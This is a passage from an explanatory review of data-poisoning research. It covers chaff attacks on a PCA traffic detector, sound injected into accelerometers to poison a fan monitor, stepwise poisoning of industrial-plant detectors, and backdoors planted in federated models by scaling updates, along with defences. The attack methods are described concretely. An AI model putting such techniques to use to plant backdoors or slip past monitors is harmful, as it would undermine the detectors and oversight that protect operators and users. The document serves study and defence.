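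The limit on the attacker's share of the traffic worked better. According to the formula, the attacker would need from 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the most distant. In simulation, the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6% for the nearest exploit, and failed at 14% and succeeded at 16% for the most distant.

The theory and the test agree unusually well, but the test relied on the theory's most convenient assumption, that ordinary traffic never drifts. The simulated stream drew its ordinary requests at random, and repeatedly, from one fixed set. A given percentage of the data is also harder to supply in some settings than in others. Supplying 6% of the requests to a busy website is expensive and conspicuous, but a person holding a vibrating tool against a fan supplies all the readings for as long as he stays, so the straight-line result for full control applies.

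### Tilting a model of normal traffic

Many detectors store more than a mean. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied one that monitors a backbone, the long-distance core of a network, for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. The fullest account is Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). The researchers used recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 15 links between 12 nodes, and so 144 possible flows from an entry point to an exit point.

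The operator of such a network sees the total traffic on each link but not the separate flows. Links that carry the same flows get busier and quieter together, so principal component analysis (PCA) can find a few combinations of links that account for most of the variation. Four combinations were enough for Abilene. The detector subtracts the part of each new measurement that these combinations explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Every week, it relearns the combinations from the previous week's traffic.

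An attacker who plans a flood along one route can prepare by sending extra traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along that route during the training week. The amount of chaff has to vary, because PCA captures variation and a constant extra load would only shift the mean that it subtracts. If traffic on the route varies enough, PCA gives the route more weight in one of its main combinations. The flood then fits the variation that PCA treats as normal, so little of it is left in the remainder.

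Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers with different amounts of information. The first knew nothing about the traffic and added fixed amounts of false traffic, or chaff, at random moments. The second could see the link where he entered the network and added chaff only when it was busier than average, which exaggerated the natural peaks. The third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but it gave the researchers an idea of the method's limits. Even the third attacker did best by adding chaff only along the route he meant to flood, so a realistic attacker who watches one link is already using roughly the best strategy. Nelson reports that small volumes of chaff could compromise the detector, and that with moderate volumes it performed little better than random guessing.

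Chaff can itself set off the alarm, so the attacker benefits from spreading the attack over more rounds of retraining. Barreno and colleagues had already shown this for a version of the centroid detector that starts with no data and retrains in rounds. An attacker with only six rounds needs at least 3,125 points to move the centre five radii, while one with unlimited rounds needs about 55. The researchers called the PCA equivalent the Boiling Frog attack. Each week the detector removes everything it flagged and retrains on the rest. The attacker starts with a little chaff and multiplies the amount by a fixed factor every week, so each week's model has already adjusted to nearly as much chaff as the next week brings.

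The researchers tried increasing the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect, but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same work, reports that a moderately longer campaign needs much less chaff. Using the current model to clean the training data is weak protection, because the attacker's earlier chaff helped train that model.

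### The ANTIDOTE defence

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues built, still uses a few main combinations but measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which squares each reading's distance from the mean and so gives extreme readings heavy weight. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median.

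For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to about 22.6, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

No quick exact method exists for finding the combinations that maximise this measure, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, which tries a grid of angles and narrows in on the best. ANTIDOTE also replaces the mean with a multidimensional median. The original alarm threshold assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but the researchers saw more large values than a bell curve predicts, and with PCA-GRID that threshold would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. They calculated a new threshold from the Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

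On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as ordinary PCA. When chaff made up 10% of the traffic on the target flow, ordinary PCA became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. The advantage held for nearly all of the 144 flows. Even without poisoning, ordinary PCA had a blind spot for floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, because flows between those cities dominated its model and a flood there left little remainder. ANTIDOTE largely removed that blind spot.

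An attacker would need to control half of the readings to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far, but one with a smaller share, such as 40%, can still push it some distance. The evidence also comes from simulated chaff added to one network's recordings. Still, ANTIDOTE improves on a longer memory in one important respect, because it limits the influence of extreme readings while still retraining every week.

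### Automated learning on IoT traffic, 2026

Later stream learners are more complicated than a mean or a handful of combinations. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five of them, all decision trees or groups of decision trees, on a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Online AutoML software automatically prepares data and chooses a model that learns item by item. In one attack, the researchers gave randomly chosen training items the wrong label, and in another they added random noise of up to 10% of each measurement's range.

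With 40% of labels wrong, accuracy fell from 0.898 to 0.191 for one learner, Leveraging Bagging, and from 0.936 to 0.286 for another, Streaming Random Patches. A plain Hoeffding tree had an accuracy of 0.942 and a precision of 0.888 both before and after the attack. A program would get the same scores by always giving the more common answer, so the tree had probably learned nothing that the attack could spoil. Noise had less consistent effects, and at 40% it raised one learner's accuracy.

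The defence, adversarial training, adds an attacked copy of each batch to the training data. When it was used against wrong labels, Streaming Random Patches scored 0.112 with no attack and 0.906 when every label was wrong. This is probably because the data seem to have only two classes, so changing a wrong label corrects it. The defence would then add correct labels to a completely poisoned stream and wrong labels to a clean one. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that their findings affirm the effectiveness of adversarial training, but these figures don't support using it on a device that is usually not under attack.

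Their results on drift detectors, which watch a learner's errors for signs that the data have changed, are more useful. The most sensitive of the three detectors they tried reported 13 drifts for the Hoeffding tree on clean data. An engineer could not use its alarms to find poisoned items, because none coincided with a wrongly labelled item in any test, and under noise at most one alarm per test coincided with a poisoned item, in one case one out of 24.

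The study does little to change the earlier findings. It used one dataset without repeated runs. Its simulated attacker corrupts items at random instead of steering the learner towards a target, and also changes labels, which an outsider who can only send traffic may be unable to do. The researchers describe corrupting 40% of the training data as a mild attack, although Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed at most about 15%. The study gives no limit on how far a patient attacker with 5% of the traffic could move any of the five learners.

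## From 2017: false sensor signals become false training data

The attackers in the network studies could send any traffic they liked. A vibration monitor accepts no messages from unknown senders, so an attacker has to change what its sensor measures. In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to make motion sensors report movement that had not happened (*WALNUT*). Later researchers gave false readings to detectors that learn from the readings they receive, first with data from industrial plants and then with a real fan.

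### Sound that registers as motion

An accelerometer measures changes in speed, and vibration is a rapid series of them. The cheap kind used in phones and fitness bands is a chip with a tiny mass on springs inside it. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. If a mass m moves a distance d on springs of stiffness k, the acceleration is

a = −kd / m

The chip therefore only has to measure d, which it does electrically. Anything else that moves the mass produces the same signal. Sound is a pressure wave, so it pushes the mass slightly. At the resonant frequency, at which the mass naturally swings, these small pushes add up, like well-timed pushes on a playground swing. For one chip that Trippel and colleagues tested, that frequency was 2.9 kilohertz (kHz), the pitch of a shrill whistle.

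An amplifier then strengthens the signal, a filter removes high frequencies, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals and turns it into numbers. The filter should remove a 2.9 kHz signal, but in many chips it removes only part of it. The converter samples the rest too slowly to follow it. Suppose it takes 100 readings a second and the tone is 2,903 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). Between one reading and the next, the tone completes 29 full cycles and 3% of another, so each reading falls slightly later in the cycle. Together the readings trace a false 3 Hz wave, an effect called aliasing. An attacker can set the false vibration's frequency by changing the tone's pitch, and its strength by changing the volume.

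The amplifier can also cause false readings. A signal that exceeds its range loses its peaks, and if the amplifier cuts more from one side than from the other, the signal's average is no longer zero. The chip then reports a false, steady acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and could produce false vibration readings in 15 and false steady acceleration readings in 13. With a five-dollar speaker, they added 3,000 steps an hour to the count on a Fitbit fitness band. In another test, a phone ran an app that steered a toy car by the phone's movements. Playing a music file on the phone shook its accelerometer, which let the music control the car. The attacker never touches the device or sees its data, but does need another device of the same model to find the right frequency.

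Encryption is no more help here than it was for the radios, because the reading is already false when the converter produces it. Filtering the readings afterwards doesn't help much either, because a false 3 Hz wave in the converter's output looks the same as one from a machine that is really shaking three times a second.

Precise control is harder than these demonstrations suggest. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues pointed out that earlier attacks had ignored small drifts in the rate at which converters take readings, and that few had shown effective control over sensors inside real systems. Because of aliasing, even a small drift can substantially change the frequency of the false wave. In the example above, that frequency is the difference between the tone's frequency and 29 times the sampling rate, so if the rate changes from 100 to 100.1 readings a second, the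 false wave moves from 3 Hz to almost zero.

A second sensor helps expose false readings mainly when the attacker can't reach it too. A device can estimate its tilt from several measurements at once, often with a Kalman filter, a calculation that weights each source by its expected reliability. A false reading from one sensor would then conflict with the others. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (Ino, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Nashimoto and colleagues defeated a tilt sensor of this kind in 2018 by combining several ways of falsifying measurements, including sound.

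The fitness band and the toy car did not learn, so the false movement ended with the sound.

### Poisoning a plant's detector

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies detectors that watch industrial plants for attacks. In a waterworks, for example, a controller switches the pumps on and off according to readings from a level sensor in a tank. An attacker who takes over the sensor can report that a full tank is nearly empty, and the controller will keep filling it until it overflows. The detector receives the same readings as the controller and should raise an alarm, because the false level doesn't fit the readings from the flow meter and the pump.

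Their detector was an autoencoder, the kind of network that the *TinyOL* researchers trained on their fan. It compresses a short run of readings into fewer numbers, tries to reconstruct the readings from those numbers, and raises an alarm if the error is above a fixed threshold. Operators retrain it regularly, and Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that operators leave out any readings that set off an alarm, as the vibration monitor's guard did.

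The attacker therefore has to meet three conditions at once. Every false reading he uses for training must pass without an alarm, the planned attack must pass after the retraining, and ordinary readings must still pass, because a detector that suddenly starts raising false alarms will attract an engineer's attention. So he has to work in small steps between retrainings, as in the Boiling Frog attack. The detector also examines overlapping runs of readings, so a single false value appears in several runs and has to fit what comes before and after it. This forces the attacker to falsify a much longer stretch than the attack itself will last.

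Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to find sequences of false readings that would train the detector to accept a planned attack. The first, which they called interpolation, starts from ordinary readings and tries a sequence halfway to the planned attack. If the detector flags the sequence, the program takes a smaller step. If the detector accepts it, the program retrains the detector on it and continues from there until the planned attack passes. The second, called back-gradient optimisation, runs the detector's training steps in reverse to calculate how a small change in a false sequence would alter the trained weights, and therefore the detector's error on the planned attack. It then changes the sequence to reduce that error.

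In the threat model, the attacker had full knowledge, including the detector's weights and retraining schedule, but controlled only one sensor. The attacker could not send different values to the controller and the detector.

### Why the first results looked reassuring

The main test used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings include attacks staged by the plant's operators, and Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten that falsified a sensor's signal. They could not hide any of the ten at full size, but they could hide four after scaling them down to between about a third and 70% of the original size.

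Changes to the detector stopped even those four attacks. One had needed no poisoning because the reduced attack already fell below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that physical data are hard to poison because the laws of physics tie the readings together. If the level in a tank falls, the water must have gone somewhere, so an attacker has fewer ways to fake the level undetected when the model also receives readings from the valves and pumps.

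Tests on artificial waves supported the same conclusion. To hide a change of 0.4 in a signal that ranged from −1 to 1, the interpolation program needed more false data than the detector was originally trained on. When the detector read the signal in short overlapping segments, neither program could hide a significant change that raised the reading above its usual maximum, which is often the kind of change an attacker wants to make.

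### The 2022 tests

Two years later, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reported much more worrying results. It developed the two programs further and tested them on seven of the SWaT attacks, with four run lengths. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and back-gradient optimisation in 20. Interpolation never needed more than 39 false sequences, and often needed only one or two. Its three failures all involved an attack that gradually lowered the reported water level, against a detector with the stricter threshold of 0.1.

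The detectors in these tests modelled three or four signals each, but related sensors did not give the protection that the earlier study had found. The attacks probably explain part of the difference. Kravchik and colleagues did not know the plant's true readings during the staged attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering clean recordings, and no change was larger than the sensor's normal range. In the 2020 tests, one false reading had reached 1.8 on a scale where 1 was the highest value in the training data. The new attacks were presumably easier to hide, although they would still have overflowed or emptied a tank.

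With artificial waves that ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the programs could usually hide a change of between 0.4 and 0.9 if the false value stayed within that range, but mostly only 0.3 or 0.4 if it went above the top. A level that is normal at another time of day is easier to pass off as normal now than a level the detector has never seen. Kravchik and colleagues also found that with unlimited time the programs could make the detector accept almost any change its output layer could represent. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's result for an attacker who supplies all the data to a detector with a limited memory.

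An attacker who doesn't know the detector's design has a harder task, though perhaps not as hard as the paper suggests. The researchers took false sequences that worked against detectors trained by one method and tried them on detectors trained by two others. They report that 40% and 28% of the successes carried over. But their table lists 16 original successes, of which 13 and 9 carried over, so the rates should be about 81% and 56%. False data prepared for detectors that examined short runs also tended to work on detectors that examined longer ones. Against a different kind of network, none of the 70 combinations they tried succeeded, although the poisoning reduced that network's error on the planned attack.

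### When the plant reacts

Unlike a recording, a working plant responds to an attacker. A controller that receives a false reading acts on it, which changes the other readings the detector receives. To study this, Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that turns four gases into two liquids. Twenty controllers keep the plant within safe limits and shut it down if it goes outside them. The attacker aimed to cause a shutdown in a different part of the plant from the false sensor, after the tampering had ended.

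In one attack, the attacker adds 7 to the sensor reading for the flow out of a vessel called the separator for nearly three hours. The flow appears too high, so the controller closes a valve. The true flow drops and liquid builds up behind the valve until the plant settles into a new balance. When the attacker stops, the sensor reports the true flow, which is far too low. The controller opens the valve, liquid rushes into the next vessel, and the level there rises past its safety limit. The plant then shuts down, although all the sensor readings are now correct.

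Poisoning makes such a plan harder to carry out because each false sequence also disturbs the plant. The controllers absorb a small disturbance, but a large one can trigger the shutdown too early. Whether the same attack caused a shutdown depended on when it began, and in tests of one attack, shutdowns became more frequent after poisoning. The detector also flagged the false data when the researchers failed to predict how the other signals would respond.

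They solved this by training two more models for each attack, one to predict the plant's other signals and one to predict a shutdown. The attacker sent false training data only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was low, and launched the final attack only when that chance was above 80%. They replaced back-gradient optimisation, which had become too erratic, with interpolation. It worked in all four scenarios.

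| False reading | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | False sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of one gas, raised for 3 hours | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow, raised for 2.9 hours | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow, lowered for 2 hours | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow, fixed for 1.9 hours | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. But this attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and could practise on an exact copy of the plant. Just one of his shutdown predictors used more than 19,000 test cases. Kravchik and colleagues argue that states attack industrial plants and can obtain such knowledge. That seems fair for a power station but less plausible for a single factory fan, whose owner is more likely to face someone with a grudge and limited time.

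### Making the attack cost more

Lowering the alarm threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps. In the researchers' tests, the attacker needed more false sequences as the threshold fell, and below a certain level the attack failed. On the SWaT data, they could reduce the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. A plant with noisier signals could not lower it as far without causing them.

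Examining longer runs of readings also helped, and it reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for runs of 40.

The third defence was to run two detectors side by side, one with short runs and one with long ones, and raise the alarm if either flagged an anomaly. On artificial data, hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 false sequences against the short-run detector, 5 against the long-run detector and 62 against the pair. The attack still succeeded, but the increase is useful because each false sequence takes time and gives a human operator another chance to notice something.

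All three defences require the detector to check data before learning from them. The vibration monitor in Ino and colleagues' experiment had no such check while it was learning.

### The fan and the loudspeaker

Ino and colleagues combined the two lines of work by using sound to poison a learning detector. They wanted the detector to treat a particular fault in a cooling fan as normal. They attacked a design from earlier work by Sunaga, Matsutani and others on learning in small devices, having already poisoned a simpler version of it.

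The experiment used two identical fans glued together, one above the other, with an accelerometer fixed on top. A small weight on one blade of the upper fan made it vibrate abnormally. Running only the lower fan gave the normal state, and running only the upper fan gave the faulty one. This let the same sensor record both states, which matters because sensors of the same model often differ. A loudspeaker above the fans played the attacker's sound.

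The sensor took 100 readings a second along one axis. The researchers converted each run of 800 readings, or eight seconds of vibration, into a frequency spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. The faulty fan differed from the healthy one mainly in a peak at 2.88 Hz.

The detector was an autoencoder with 800 inputs, a middle layer of only 10 units and 800 outputs. It never changes the weights leading into the middle layer, which keep their initial values. Learning changes only the output weights, β, and does so one spectrum at a time:

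new β = β + P hᵀ (x − hβ)

Here x is the new spectrum, h is the middle layer's response to it, and hβ is the network's reconstruction of x. (The raised T means h is turned on its side so that the matrices multiply correctly.) The part in brackets is the error, so a spectrum that the network already reconstructs well causes almost no change. P is a matrix that the detector also updates each time, and it makes the corrections smaller as the detector processes more spectra. The result is the same as fitting all the past spectra together, but the detector doesn't need to store any of them, so the method suits a very small device.

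One such network may be too small to learn the behaviour of a machine that has several normal speeds, so the design allows for several networks, or models, each trained on one kind of normal behaviour. Every model reconstructs each new spectrum, and the detector uses only the one with the smallest error. If that error is below the threshold, the detector reports "normal".

A drift detector starts a new model when incoming spectra move too far from those the current model trained on. It averages the training spectra and, separately, the spectra that have arrived since. It then divides the distance between the two averages by the distance from the training average to the last training spectrum. In this experiment, a ratio above 2 counted as concept drift.

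After installing the monitor, the owner starts a training phase, runs the machine through its normal modes and then switches the monitor to detection. The owner doesn't have to watch or guide the training, which saves work but also makes an attack easier.

### How the detector came to accept the fault

The researchers first tested the sensor with sound and found that audible tones between 2,700 and 3,200 Hz and ultrasound between 25,300 and 25,800 Hz produced false peaks. Changing the pitch moved the peak, and changing the volume changed its height. They chose a tone of 2,806.6 Hz, which made the healthy fan's spectrum look much like the faulty fan's.

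The 2,806.6 Hz tone illustrates the problem that Tu and colleagues raised. At exactly 100 readings a second, it should produce a false wave of 6.6 Hz. A peak near 2.88 Hz would fit a true rate of about 100.3. In an earlier test, a 3,000 Hz tone gave a peak near 11 Hz, which fits almost the same rate. The attacker probably has to tune the sound to each sensor, and retune it if the sensor's timing drifts.

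The attack then went as follows:

1. The training phase began with the healthy fan running, and the detector trained its first model on normal vibration.
2. The loudspeaker came on. The fan was still healthy, but the sensor now reported a peak like the one that the weighted blade would cause.
3. The average of the recent spectra moved away from the trained centre. When the distance passed 2, the drift detector treated the change as a new normal mode and started a second model.
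4. The second model trained on the false spectra, and the loudspeaker went off.
5. In the detection phase, the healthy fan ran again. The first model reconstructed its vibration well, and the detector reported "normal", as it should.
6. The faulty fan ran. The first model's error was high, but the second model's was below the threshold. The detector used the smaller error and reported "normal".

In a comparison run without the loudspeaker, the detector had only the first model and correctly reported the faulty fan as abnormal.

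This attack is much easier than the one on the chemical plant. There, the attacker had to approach his target in small steps, because any large change would set off the alarm and be excluded from the training data. Here, the attacker needs a large, sudden change, because the drift detector responds to it by starting a new model. During the training phase, the system treats every sensor reading as normal.

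The second model also starts with no data from the healthy fan, so genuine spectra don't dilute the attacker's. A single model that weighted all its data equally would presumably take longer to mislead as the data accumulated, as with the network detector that kept every point. Because the first model stays intact, the healthy fan sets off no false alarms, and the monitor seems to the owner to work perfectly.

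Starting early still helps the attacker, because the drift detector averages all the spectra received since the first model finished training. Suppose the false spectra lie six units from the trained centre and the ordinary ones average out at the centre. After 100 ordinary spectra, it takes about 50 false ones to move the average two units from the centre. After 1,000, it takes about 500.

### How far the experiment goes

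The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it covers only one arrangement of fans and one fault. The detector used one of the sensor's three axes. A real fault might also show up on the other two, where the same sound could have a different effect. Although the title refers to on-device learning, a PC computed the spectra and ran the detector, and a Raspberry Pi only collected the readings. This probably doesn't affect the attack, since the same calculations on a smaller processor should give much the same results. The researchers also set the alarm threshold by hand, and a different threshold might have rejected the imitation.

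The access and knowledge the attacker needs are the more serious limit. He has to be near the monitor, or have a loudspeaker there, during training. He also has to know in advance what the fault will look like to the sensor. Ino and colleagues could record the faulty fan and adjust the sound on the same sensor they were about to attack. A real attacker would have to practise on another sensor and hope the two behaved alike, or cause the fault himself so that he could measure it.

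The sound was also audible. Ino and colleagues say that inaudible ultrasound would work equally well. They did produce false peaks with it, but the sensor was less sensitive to ultrasound, and they did not use it for the poisoning. A 2.8 kHz whistle might go unnoticed in a loud factory, but in a quiet plant room somebody would probably look for the source.

Ino and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on other sensors and other kinds of network. Attacks on other sensors seem likely to work wherever an attacker can imitate the signal. How easily an attacker could poison another learner depends on its update rule. In the plant studies, poisoning was much harder when the device did not learn from data it classified as abnormal.

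### Checking the data before learning from them

The best place to stop a false vibration is before the converter. Trippel and colleagues recommend amplifiers and filters that can handle the resonant frequency, but a new chip design doesn't protect devices already in use. For those devices, they propose two software changes that both exploit the regularity of the sound.

Aliasing produces a smooth false wave only when readings come at regular intervals. If the device takes them at slightly random times, the tone no longer looks like a slow, regular vibration. The other method combines pairs of readings taken half a cycle of the resonant frequency apart, which is about 170 microseconds at 2.9 kHz. The unwanted tone has opposite values at those two moments and cancels out, while a real vibration of a few hertz barely changes between them.

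These methods reduce false vibration of the kind used against the fan. They don't remove the steady false acceleration from an overloaded amplifier, because that error is already in the signal before the converter samples it. Many accelerometers also have the converter built in, so a device's software may be unable to choose when to take readings.

A device can also compare sensors with one another, as the plant detectors do with flows and levels, though with mixed results. Two extra sensors stopped three attacks in the 2020 study, but modelling three or four signals did not stop most of the attacks in the 2022 study. Kravchik and colleagues note that backup sensors protect better against accidental faults than against attackers, since sensors in the same place usually share the same protection and often the same supplier. A second accelerometer of the same model, next to the first, would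 be affected by the same loudspeaker. A sensor that measures something else, such as the motor's current, would be harder to manipulate with sound.

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a newer kind of check, in which a language model examines the data. They took phone and watch recordings labelled with activities such as "walking" or "sitting", and replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. They then gave short stretches of the sensor readings to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini, and asked whether the label was false and what the right one would be. The aim is to correct bad examples, instead of throwing them away, before training a model to recognise activities.

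On one dataset, the researchers tested 14 swaps between easily confused activities, such as walking and jogging, without showing the models any examples. ChatGPT-4 flagged all 14 and named the right activity in 13. Gemini flagged 13 and ChatGPT-3.5 flagged 11, but each named the right activity outright only twice. Given three examples of each activity, all three models flagged and corrected every false label in all the datasets.

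Every sample in the test had a false label, so a program that always answered "poisoned" would also have had a perfect detection score. The test gives no false-alarm rate, which matters more for a device that is usually not under attack. The corrections are better evidence than the detection score, because a program can't name the right activity by giving the same answer every time. They show that a language model with a few examples can recognise what somebody was doing from raw sensor readings.

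Mithsara and colleagues acknowledge that sending readings to a remote model takes time and puts private data at risk. Avoiding that transfer was one of the main reasons for learning on the device. They suggest, as future work, a small model on the device, which would avoid the privacy problem if the device had enough memory and power to run it.

Their method also addresses a different attack, because it assumes that the readings are true and looks for labels that don't match them. On the fan, the readings were false and nobody had labelled them. A language model could perhaps have recognised the new peak as typical of an unbalanced blade, but the monitor's maker could also recognise such patterns and program the device not to learn them as normal. That would work only for faults the maker had thought of.

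A simpler check for the fan is to compare the number of models with the number of normal modes, which the owner knows without analyzing the signal. Ino and colleagues' fan had one normal mode, but after the attack the detector had two models. If the device had asked for confirmation before it started the second model, an attentive owner would have had reason to refuse. However, this check requires someone to be there to answer, and the design was supposed to let the owner start the training and walk away.

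## From 2018: devices that learn together

The loudspeaker attack on the fan changed only one monitor. Some manufacturers have their devices share what they learn, so a false lesson on one device can reach the whole fleet. Clancy and Goergen had imagined false behaviour passing from radio to radio through the air. Federated learning can spread it more directly, because every device downloads the combined result from one server.

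### One round of federated learning

A phone keyboard that predicts the next word is a typical example. The maker wants the model to learn from what people type without collecting their messages, so training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the phones at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, which stay on the phone.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which is the difference between the model it trained and the model it received.
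4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the current model.

The server never sees the data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training. An attacker can exploit this by giving a device false data and letting its own software compute the update, as in the attacks on sensors. Or he can break into the device and write the update himself, which researchers call model poisoning. Breaking in is harder, but it lets him influence devices that he hasn't broken into.

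### Replacing the shared model

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can offset the server's averaging by scaling up a single update. Suppose the server averages 100 updates, and the attacker wants to raise one of the model's weights from 0.50 to 0.53. Averaging would shrink a change of 0.03 to 0.0003, so the attacker sends a change of 3.00, which averaging shrinks to 0.03.

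He can do the same for every weight at once. If G is the current model and X is the one he wants to install, he sends 100 × (X − G), and the server computes

new model = G + (X − G) + (sum of the other 99 updates) / 100

The first two terms add up to X. The last term is small once the model has nearly settled, because honest updates then reflect differences between individual users and mostly cancel out. Earlier in training, the updates are still similar, so they don't cancel out. If each of the other phones raised the weight by 0.02, for example, the weight would end up at about 0.55 instead of 0.53.

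The attacker trains X on a mixture of ordinary examples and backdoor examples, so it still does its normal job well. He doesn't need to know the multiplier in advance, because he can raise it a little each time the server picks his device and test the model that comes back.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, 100 simulated devices learned to classify small photographs, and the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. In the other, about 83,000 Reddit users stood in for phone owners, and the attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a word he chose, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The server picked 10 devices a round for the photographs and 100 for the sentences. The multiplier was 100 in both tests, despite the smaller number of devices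 picked for the photographs, because in that test the server added only a tenth of the average each round.

A single update from one device immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The success rate then declined as uncompromised devices kept training. Feeding false data to one device for one round achieved nothing.

With repeated attempts, 8 compromised devices out of 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50%. An attacker using only false data would need 400 according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of the devices (about 2,000) according to its results section. On either figure, someone who can reach only the sensors is in a much weaker position than someone who controls a device's software.

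In the photograph test, only the attacker's devices held pictures with the trigger. This made the attack easier, because no honest device was training the model to label green cars as cars.

### A cap on each update

An update 100 times its natural size is easy to spot, and the obvious defence is to limit the size. The server measures an update's size as the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If the size exceeds a cap c, the server scales the whole update down to size c. When the server averages 100 updates, one device can then move the model by at most c/100 in a round.

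If X is at a distance of 1 from the current model and the cap is 2, the attacker can move the model at most 0.02 closer to X each round. The attack therefore takes at least 50 rounds, and more if honest updates pull the model back. Without the cap, it could take one step. The guard slowed the attack on the vibration monitor in much the same way.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by Google researchers, tested caps on the length of updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to label certain people's 7s as 1s. The server picked 30 devices a round, and in the main test one of them was always malicious. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a length below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random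 noise to the model as well weakened it. Without a cap, the attack weakened when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of the devices.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been less hopeful about caps. In their test, with 1,000 devices in the round, the attack survived capping and noise if 50 were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also damaged ordinary predictions. The length of the update also depends on the backdoor, so a cap that blocks one backdoor may let another through. With a multiplier of 80, making the model predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" took an update of length 53. The rarer opening "pasta from Astoria tastes" took only 27, while the unusual ending "palatable" took 90.

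Sun and colleagues also gave the honest devices correctly labelled examples of the 7s under attack, so honest training could repair the damage. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) chose inputs that honest devices almost never hold, so their training does not repair it, and suggested that an attacker can get such a backdoor past a cap by spreading it over several updates. *FLAME* (2021) found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a cap that was tight in the first week becomes loose later unless the server keeps lowering it.

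### Averages that ignore outliers

A server can also replace the mean with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic. It can take the median of each weight's updates, or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Another method, Krum, keeps only the model closest to its neighbours.

These methods assume that honest devices roughly agree, but federated learning is most useful when they don't. Suppose 90 phones in a round belong to people who type in English and 10 to people who type in Welsh. A weight that matters only to a Welsh word gets an update of zero from 90 phones, so the median is zero and the model never learns the word. In the Reddit test, using the median reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

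Krum can even help the attacker. Honest models scatter widely around the current shared model, so the attacker submits a backdoored model very close to it. Krum selects that model as the most typical and makes it the new shared model, so the attacker doesn't have to scale up his changes. *Attack of the Tails* reports the same result with its rare inputs.

Later tests suggest that some of these methods reduce accuracy much more than others. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared them on photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 devices, without an attack. The trimmed mean and the cap matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

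*FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to reduce the harm to unusual but honest devices. When its detector flags a device, the server replaces only the layers of that device's model that are likely to contain a backdoor, using those of the most similar trusted device, and keeps the rest.

### Hiding the updates from the server

All these defences require access to each device's update, but many designs deny the server that access to protect privacy. An update reveals something about the data used to compute it, sometimes enough to reconstruct part of that data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates.

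A simplified version with three devices works as follows. Their true changes to one weight are 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40, 7 and 12, the devices send

- 2 + 40 + 7 = 49
- 5 − 40 + 12 = −23
- −1 − 7 − 12 = −20

The server adds these up and gets 6, the correct total, but none of the three messages reveals anything about the change that device made. If the third device had a change of 300 instead of −1, the total would be 307, and the server could not trace the error to that device.

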